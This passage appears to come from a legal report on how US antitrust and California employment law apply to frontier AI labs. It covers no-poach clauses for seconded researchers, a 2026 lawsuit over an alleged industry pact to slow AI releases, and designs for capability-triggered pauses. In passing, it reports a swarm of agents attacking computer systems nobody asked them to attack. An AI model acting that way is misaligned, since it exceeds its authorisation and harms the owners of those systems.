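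That warning seems exaggerated. In Easterbrook's training example the workers gain too, since their employer would not otherwise have trained them. But the choice does affect what AI labs would have to argue. In the Ninth Circuit they could rely on the benefit of safer models to customers, much as Smith counted the benefit to hospitals in Aya. In the Seventh Circuit they would need to show that researchers benefit. They might argue that a lab that fears poaching would not offer secondments.

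### Prosecutions and the 2025 guidelines

Since 2016 the Justice Department has said it would treat naked no-poach agreements as crimes, but it has had little success with juries. *Meaningless No-Poach Litigation* (2024) counts only one guilty plea from criminal no-poach and wage-fixing cases against more than four companies and sixteen individuals. The department won its first jury conviction in April 2025, in a case about fixing home nurses' wages in Nevada.

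United States v. Patel, which the Justice Department lost, is more relevant to joint research. Prosecutors accused managers from an aerospace company and several of its engineering suppliers of agreeing not to hire each other's engineers. In 2023 the judge acquitted the defendants before the case reached the jury, because the alleged agreement had so many exceptions that engineers had kept moving between the companies. The decision suggests that a prosecutor would be unlikely to pursue a clause as narrow as clause 6, but a partial restriction could still be unlawful in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower.

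In January 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC replaced their 2016 guidance for human resources staff with new guidelines on business practices that affect workers. The agencies repeated that agreements not to recruit or hire can be crimes, and also applied the warning to franchises. Ferguson voted against the guidelines, objecting that a departing majority should not announce enforcement policy days before a new administration took over. He does not seem to have objected to enforcement itself, since in February 2025, as FTC chair, he set up a labour task force whose listed targets included no-poach, non-solicitation and no-hire agreements.

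The new administration did not immediately withdraw the guidelines, though the agencies' February 2026 inquiry could still change their approach. For now, the largest risk for the labs is probably a class action. The government only restricted the high-tech companies' conduct, but the companies had to pay their employees $435 million.

The FTC also tried to ban most non-compete clauses between employers and their own workers nationwide. A Texas court set the rule aside in 2024, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. Most questions about these clauses therefore still depend on state law, which is unusually strict in California, the state that matters most to frontier labs.

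### California law

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to employees without asking whether the restraint was reasonable. A lab in San Francisco therefore generally cannot stop a researcher from resigning and immediately joining a competitor, however short or narrow the restriction.

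AMN lost a case under this rule in a state appeals court in 2018, before it won in the Ninth Circuit. Some of its recruiters had promised not to solicit AMN's employees for at least a year after leaving, and then joined Aya. The court held the promise void. Romeo and Mesropyan's *Ninth Circuit Indicates Restrictive Covenants in Collaborative Business-to-Business Agreements* calls this decision a game changer, because California courts had upheld such promises for about 30 years. Other decisions soon undermined some lawyers' view that it applied only to recruiters, whose job is to solicit people.

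The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the separate promise between AMN and Aya was valid under state law. The federal trial court had declined to rule on Aya's state claims, and the appeal was about federal antitrust law.

Ixchel v. Biogen (2020) is the main authority on contracts between businesses. Ixchel and Forward Pharma were developing a drug for a rare neurological disease. Forward then settled a patent dispute with Biogen, which sold a drug with the same active ingredient. In return for $1.25 billion, Forward agreed, among other things, to stop working with Ixchel. Ixchel argued that this promise was automatically void under Section 16600. The California Supreme Court disagreed, keeping the strict rule for promises that stop people from working after they leave a job but holding that courts should apply a rule of reason to restraints on business operations and commercial dealings.

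Clause 6 has features of both categories. It is a contract between businesses, which supports applying Ixchel's rule of reason, but the people it affects are employees. Since January 2024, Section 16600 has also expressly applied even if the person restrained did not sign the contract. A researcher could therefore argue that a no-hire clause between two labs is in effect a non-compete.

VL Systems v. Unisen (2007) suggests where a court might draw the line. A computer consultant's contract required its client to pay a fee if the client hired any of the consultant's staff within a year. The client hired someone who had answered an advertisement and had never worked on its project. The appeals court refused to enforce the clause because it was too broad, but left open whether a consultant could stop a client from soliciting employees who had worked for that client.

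A ban on approaching seconded researchers has a reasonable chance of surviving in California, but a ban on hiring them probably does not. Choosing Delaware law or signing the contract in New York would not help the labs, because a 2023 statute makes void non-competes unenforceable in California wherever and whenever the parties signed them. Keeping a void clause but promising not to sue over it would not be enough either. If the labs all followed the clause anyway, it could still hold down pay, and workers could still claim damages under Section 1.

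### Redrafting clause 6

As drafted, clause 6 is already narrower than the promises in the high-tech case. It covers only researchers who are lent to the programme, and they may still apply to a partner for a job. Changing its terms would change the likely result:

| Version | Section 1 | California law |
|---|---|---|
| No approaches to named researchers during their secondment and for six months after it | Probably ancillary | Probably valid, though not settled |
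| Clause 6 as drafted | Probably ancillary under Aya, less certain under Deslandes | Uncertain, mainly because of its length |
| No approaches to any of the partners' safety researchers | Probably too broad | Probably void |
| No hiring of seconded researchers for 12 months afterwards | Hard to justify | Probably void |
| No approaches to any employee, with no end date | Probably naked, as the government alleged in 2010 | Probably void |

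The labs should be careful about using training costs to justify the non-solicitation clause. Many researchers arrive with doctorates and years of experience that no lab paid for, so Easterbrook might say that the labs were using the clause to capture the value of the workers' own investment. A better justification is that the programme exposes these researchers to competitors, who will work with them every day and learn who solves the hard problems. An ordinary recruiter could not learn this from a list of publications. Vinson & Elkins' *Seventh Circuit Revives Former McDonald's Workers' No-Poach Suit* also discusses how comfortable companies are with introducing their key employees to each other during a collaboration.

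For the same reason, the clause can cover only people whom the programme exposes to the other labs. Suppose three labs each employ 200 safety researchers and lend ten. A ban on soliciting any of the 600 would include 570 people whom the partners had not met through the secondments. It could also slow the spread of safety knowledge. ICLE, which generally favours more lenient rules, lists employees' moves between companies among the ways one company's research benefits others.

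**The length of the ban.** Clause 6 runs from the end of the programme rather than the end of each secondment. If a researcher joined for the first three months of a two-year programme, the partners could not solicit them for another 33 months after they returned to work, which is the remaining 21 months of the programme plus 12 more. By then the partners' impressions of the researcher would be out of date. The labs should count the ban from the date each person leaves the programme. Six months might be enough, but the labs would need a reason for that figure too, such as the time it takes to publish the joint work under the researchers' names, since after publication everyone else can see who did it.

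Smith agreed with the government that calling a clause "non-solicitation" or "no-poach" does not settle its legality. The clause's practical effect still matters. If a partner may not approach a researcher but may accept an application, a researcher who is unhappy or underpaid can still move to the partner. A no-hire clause removes that option and gives the researcher's employer less reason to offer a raise.

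The difference would shrink if the labs defined solicitation too broadly. The clause should allow public advertisements, general recruitment events and conversations that the researcher starts. It should also not require researchers to tell their current employer before applying, because few would apply if their manager had to know. The labs should tell researchers about the clause before they accept a secondment, so they can refuse or ask for more pay. Disclosure would not make an overbroad clause lawful, but it would help to prevent what happened to Deslandes, who learned about the restriction after she had found a better job.

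**The market for researchers.** If clause 6 counts as ancillary, a plaintiff would have to prove harm under the rule of reason, unless a court adopted the American Antitrust Institute's quick look. The labs would be in a weaker position than McDonald's. A department manager could apply to hundreds of other restaurants, but a researcher who wants to study the most capable unreleased models has very few possible employers, and three of them would have signed the contract. The labs could argue that a court should define the market more widely to include universities, government institutes and other technology companies, and that 30 researchers are too few to affect pay generally.

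The researchers themselves might still sue. If the clause cost each of the 30 people $200,000 in pay, their total loss would be $6 million, and trebling would make it $18 million.

As a milder alternative to a non-solicitation clause, a plaintiff could suggest that each lab pay its own researchers a bonus for finishing the secondment and staying for six months. The researchers would remain free to leave and would earn more. But a richer partner could offer more than the bonus, and a lab might refuse to lend its best people if its only protection was to win a bidding war that the programme had started. The labs could combine bonuses with a short non-solicitation clause and so rely less on the clause.

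The programme also depends on researchers finishing their work. If a partner hires a seconded researcher halfway through a 12-month secondment, it could promise, with the researcher's agreement, to keep that person on the programme for the remaining six months. This would protect the research without blocking the move, so the labs would not need a no-hire clause to keep the team together. The original employer would still lose a valued researcher, but that loss is part of ordinary competition for staff unless a partner used the programme to find and approach the person.

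## Buist v. Anthropic (2026): agreements to slow development

Clause 7 of the sample agreement bars each lab from releasing a model above a set capability level until all three agree. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement with a similar effect. They allege that the companies publicly agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition.

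### Amodei's proposal and the replies

The alleged agreement centres on an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

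1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He acknowledged that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. He probably meant this as reassurance, but it also explains why a plaintiff might expect to find an agreement, since a lab that slows down loses customers unless its rivals slow down too.

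Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals on the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. Stan dates that remark to two days after the essay. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

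### What the subscribers say they lost

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. The plaintiffs ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs object that the companies did not wait for Congress or an agency to answer their request for regulation or an exemption. They do not object to the request itself, which antitrust law generally lets competitors make together. Nor do they accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. Their lead lawyer even warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

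The alleged injury is that subscribers are paying for products that will improve more slowly. Suppose an agreement delays a better model by four months, and that model would have been worth $5 a month more to each subscriber at the same price. Each subscriber would lose $20. Ten million subscribers would lose $200 million, and trebling would raise the damages to $600 million.

To prove such a loss, an expert would have to work out when each company would have released its next model without the agreement and how much more that model would have been worth. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. But a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily worth twice as much to someone who uses it to draft emails.

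The timing is a bigger problem, because the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before any slowdown that began with it could plausibly have delayed a product. They might do better with the injunction, for which they need to show only a threatened loss. If they can prove that the coordination began earlier, the claim for damages becomes easier too. Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, reports that they allege it began months before the essay.

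By early December there was no public sign of a ruling in the case, No. 3:26-cv-10693 in the Northern District of California.

### Can public statements make an agreement?

The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. As Stan reports, they say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and alleging that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Telephone and internet customers had accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted one chief executive, who told a newspaper that competing in another company's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory.

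Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939) is more useful to the subscribers. A manager of two cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He asked them to make competing cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films after their first run and stop showing those films in double features. The distributors largely went along. Nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other, but the Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

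Everyone in the AI industry could likewise see Amodei's essay and the replies. But the cinema manager's letter contained exact terms, and the distributors carried them out. The essay did not specify a capability level, a release date or the length of any delay. Musk could agree with Amodei that AI was moving too fast without promising to do anything about it.

The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of what the companies discussed in private. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post credited to ChatGPT-5.6, lists some leads. The plaintiffs allege that a working group had existed since July. OpenAI had reportedly asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law, and its chief scientist had written days before the essay that he expected voluntary slowdowns. The post concludes that these leads make the claim respectable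 but do not prove a cartel, since the working group may have discussed only testing and security. It also finds less evidence linking SpaceXAI to the group than linking the other three companies.

The plaintiffs treat talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. This seems unfair to Amodei, who said that permission was needed before certain conversations. Companies would stop asking whether their plans were lawful if courts treated asking as an admission of guilt. Altman's decision to go ahead is damaging only if OpenAI went ahead with an agreement about the pace of development. If it went ahead with testing, his remark means that OpenAI thought testing was legal.

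An earlier dispute about airline baggage fees suggests how such a case might go. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline would consider charging for a first checked bag if Delta did so first. Within weeks both airlines were charging $15. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge let the case continue based on public statements like this one. The airlines won in 2017 because the evidence was also consistent with each airline deciding independently.

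The FTC can also use its own statute to challenge an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. It did so after the head of Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, described on a 2004 investor call how a price war with its only rival could end. The FTC would have a much weaker case against an essay that asks for government permission first.

### Anthropic's own delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.) Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and would wait 14 days before using each one for capabilities research.

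Section 1 covers a promise to OpenAI to delay the next Claude by six weeks, but not Anthropic's own decision to do so, even though the wait is the same for customers. Anthropic may hope that competitors follow its example, and they may, as long as each decides for itself.

The Buist plaintiffs could argue that Anthropic delayed to keep its side of the bargain. Courts treat a company's action as a sign of an agreement if it would hurt the company unless competitors did the same, and a leading lab that stops training for six weeks gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Anthropic could answer that better security is worth having whatever OpenAI does. That answer would be stronger if Anthropic had recorded this reasoning internally before the decision, without mentioning any assurance from a competitor.

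Anthropic had earlier made a statement that would be harder to defend as a purely independent decision. Felstead quotes an essay from the Anthropic Institute, published before his own in June, which said that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". If a competitor had accepted this conditional offer and the two had started checking each other's compliance, they would have had an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, so the labs need to be careful how they respond to each other.

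### Does the testing need clause 7?

The labs in the sample agreement would have signed a contract, so they could not deny that they had agreed. They would have to defend clause 7 as ancillary to their joint testing.

If Clause 7 were crossed out, as Taft's test suggests, the labs would still exchange unreleased models, lend staff and build the test suite. They could also keep testing a model after it went on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The clause therefore seems unnecessary for the research.

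Clause 7 also restricts far more than the research could justify. Suppose lab A finishes a model above the capability level on 1 March, lab B finishes one on 1 May and lab C on 1 July. Lab C has a strong commercial reason to refuse consent until July, and the clause does not require it to give a reason. Lab A would lose 122 days, about one doubling on METR's estimate, even if its model had passed every test in March. The clause would apply even if the programme had never tested the model.

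Felstead notes that the Supreme Court has said agreements between competitors to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. A ban on releasing finished products looks like such an agreement. The labs might reply that courts shouldn't automatically condemn agreements about the pace of AI because they have little experience with them. The judge who approved the car makers' settlement did call the government's theory "novel", although the decree banned agreed installation dates. But even if a court chose the quick look, the labs would have to justify clause 7 before anyone had proved its effect on the market.

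The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would not guarantee them the full rule of reason either. With narrow exceptions, its definition of a joint research venture excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products.

A much shorter promise would have a better chance of being allowed. The labs could agree that any lab submitting a model for testing will not release that model until the test ends or 21 days have passed, whichever comes first. In the example, lab A could release its model by 22 March regardless of what the test found or the other labs wanted. Labs B and C would remain free to release theirs.

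The labs could explain that the testing needs this promise because a partner that assigns ten researchers to a three-week test wants the results while the owner can still change the model. If the owner could launch on the third day, partners might send fewer people or wait for the public version. A plaintiff could respond that the owner should submit its model three weeks earlier, but labs often change a model until shortly before release. The promise would probably count as ancillary because the test determines how long it lasts. One reason for the fixed limit is to keep the labs from lengthening tests whenever a competitor has fallen behind.

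### A pause triggered by a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more ambitious design, in which dangerous capabilities trigger the pause. As Felstead describes it, developers test frontier models for such capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, reduce it and resume once the model meets a safety threshold they defined in advance.

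Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. Suppose lab A's model can break into computer networks without human help, while lab B is developing a similar model that has not failed any test.

| Form of the pause | What happens after lab A's model fails | Antitrust risk, as Felstead sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself whether to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
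| Auditor-run | Each lab has separately promised the same auditor to stop when told | More defensible than a direct agreement, but still a concern |
| Binding | Each lab has promised the others to stop | High, since a court may treat it as a naked limit on output |

A voluntary slowdown may not achieve much. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused, and Felstead suggests that none could be confident the others would follow.

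The auditor solves part of this problem by letting each lab check that its competitors have signed the same contract. But that also makes the separate contracts look like one agreement. Each lab accepts the auditor's terms because the others have, much as the film distributors accepted the cinema manager's terms. Felstead's main concern is that one company's failed test would reduce another company's output.

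The labs could avoid that effect by making each promise cover only the lab's own model. If lab A's model failed, lab A would stop, while lab B would promptly have its own model tested and continue unless that model failed too. If lab B's model passed, lab B could win customers from lab A, which would give both labs a reason to build models that pass. Under the original design, lab B would gain nothing from building a safer model. The narrower version would preserve competition but provide less safety, because lab B's test might miss a danger.

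Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties, are the ones that prove an agreement. This is a serious problem for companies that want to coordinate informally and later deny having agreed. The detail mostly helps labs that sign a contract, because they have already admitted the agreement, and precise terms about what starts and ends a pause would let a court compare the restraint with the danger found. Of these terms, Clause 7 has only a capability level.

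### Why danger is not a defence in itself

The natural argument for any of these agreements is that a race to build powerful AI is dangerous. The main obstacle to that argument is National Society of Professional Engineers (1978), where the engineers' position had much in common with the labs'.

The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society said that if engineers bid against each other, some would win work with low prices and then cut corners on design, so bridges and buildings might fail. Like the labs, the engineers were worried about people outside the contract, such as drivers crossing a bridge.

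The Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Justice Stevens accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but pointed out that cars, medicines, food and aircraft parts can all be dangerous, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Congress had decided that competition generally leads to better goods as well as cheaper ones.

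Under the ruling, an engineer could still refuse a job priced too low to do safely, clients could still choose an expensive engineer with a good reputation, and governments could still set building standards. The Court objected to competitors deciding for every client that price should not matter yet. Labs that agreed to slow down would similarly be deciding for every customer that the next model should come later.

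Later cases have followed the same reasoning. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence. In Alston, the Court again rejected the argument that a restraint should be excused because it serves important social aims other than competition.

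Felstead thinks frontier AI may be different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction, so a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by test results. That is possible, but Stevens rejected an argument about public safety, and a lower court would struggle to explain why a larger danger changes the principle. Arguments about the size of the danger are better made to Congress.

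### When safety does count

The labs have a stronger case if they argue that safety is part of what customers buy. A business that uses an AI agent does not want it to leak passwords or delete files. If joint tests find such faults and the labs fix them, customers get a better product, and antitrust law treats better products as a benefit of competition.

United States v. Brown University (1993) offers some support for this approach. The Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to compare how much each admitted student's family should pay. The government called this price fixing. The Third Circuit held that the trial judge should have considered MIT's claims that the agreement improved education and gave poorer students more choice. It distinguished the engineers' case, in which the engineers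 had taken an option away, because MIT said that its agreement widened students' options. MIT settled before the courts applied the test again.

The joint testing fits that description better than clause 7 does, because tests give customers new information, while a release ban withholds a product they might want. If customers value safety enough to wait for it, a lab can delay its own model and advertise the results. The labs could reply that customers cannot tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, so a lab that waits gets no reward. That may well be true now, but publishing comparable test results would address the problem without stopping anyone from releasing a model.

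A harder problem is that many of the benefits would go to people outside the market. Suppose a joint six-week delay has these effects:

| Who is affected | Lost use of better models | Expected harm avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs' customers | $300 million | $100 million | Loss of $200 million |
| Everyone else | None | $2 billion | Gain of $2 billion |
| Total | $300 million | $2.1 billion | Gain of $1.8 billion |

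A government deciding whether to require the delay would count all the effects, but a court that followed the American Antitrust Institute's approach would count only those in the first row, and the labs would lose. Even courts that have considered benefits in a second market have usually looked at buyers or sellers there, as the Supreme Court did with the fans in Alston. People who might be harmed by an AI-run cyberattack are not buying or selling anything. So the more the labs' argument rests on protecting the whole public, the less it may help them under Section 1.

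The reason for the restriction is that the figures in the second row would come from the companies that wanted the agreement, and a judge would have little way to check them. The 21-day testing promise avoids this problem because the labs can defend it by showing which faults the tests found and how many the labs fixed before customers got the model.

### The dispute over an exemption

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether labs need an exemption, but they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Both can be right if the work Altman wants to begin is testing and standards, which existing law often allows, while Amodei was thinking of coordinating the pace of development. OpenAI reportedly approached Congress about a slowdown, which suggests that it also saw a difference between the two.

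It is also unclear how much the labs are asking for. Amodei called for a narrow waiver, but Law360 reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", and Ferguson, the FTC chair, has questioned the companies' sincerity. The senior US official who wanted to hear more about safety collaborations was more open, but did not endorse an exemption.

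Critics outside government are no more trusting. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still profit, because a slowdown gives its competitors fewer chances to overtake it.

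Supporters of an exemption can cite Felstead's warning that a lab's lawyers may advise against a useful collaboration even if it would probably survive in court, because the lab could face years of litigation, treble damages and suits by state attorneys general. That is a good reason to protect the exchange of test results and warnings, but a weaker reason to let labs set the pace of the whole industry, because there the fear of being sued may be preventing agreements that would harm customers.

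The Senate bill's narrow exemption for sharing information about certain AI threats would apparently protect a lab that warned its competitors about an attack, but not clause 7. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that American AI legislation had largely stalled, though Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

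The universities' history shows that even a narrow exemption can lead to litigation. After the MIT case, Congress let universities that admitted students without regard to their finances agree on common principles for financial aid. In 2022 former students sued 16 universities, and soon added a 17th, claiming that some had favoured wealthy applicants and so had never qualified for the exemption. By 2024, ten had agreed to pay a total of $284 million without admitting liability. An exemption for "safety conversations" would raise similar disputes about which conversations were really about safety.

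Congress could also set the pace of AI development. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring companies to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Congress could also count the benefits to everyone, which a court deciding a Section 1 case may not be able to do. But Felstead thinks such a law is the least likely solution in the near term, and a badly chosen threshold would bind every company until Congress changed it.

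### What a business review letter can protect

The labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a proposed arrangement without new legislation. The department considers only future conduct, so it would not review a slowdown that the labs had already started. It normally makes both the request and its answer public.

A favourable letter would greatly reduce the risk of prosecution. The department states in its rules that it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared when the companies had disclosed everything. A letter can also help other companies understand the law. In 2000, for example, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a proposal for energy companies to share cybersecurity information, partly because the companies would not discuss prices or other sensitive commercial plans.

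But a letter does not bind a court, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so it would not have prevented the Buist lawsuit. The department can also change its view. In 2015 it issued a letter clearing a patent policy of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a standards organisation. In 2020, under a different administration, it issued a supplement criticising how people had used that letter.

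The labs could reduce the risk of private suits over the testing programme by notifying the agencies under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. A letter and a notification together would usefully protect the testing. Clause 7 would probably get neither, because the Act does not cover it and the department is unlikely to approve it.

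The closest thing to Amodei's waiver in existing law may be a provision of the Defense Production Act that lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements between companies. Participants have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones, for what they do under the agreement. The government used the provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the President would have to find a threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general would have to conclude that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose. Only the government can start this process, and an administration that dismisses the labs' request as an attempt to keep out competitors has little reason to do so.
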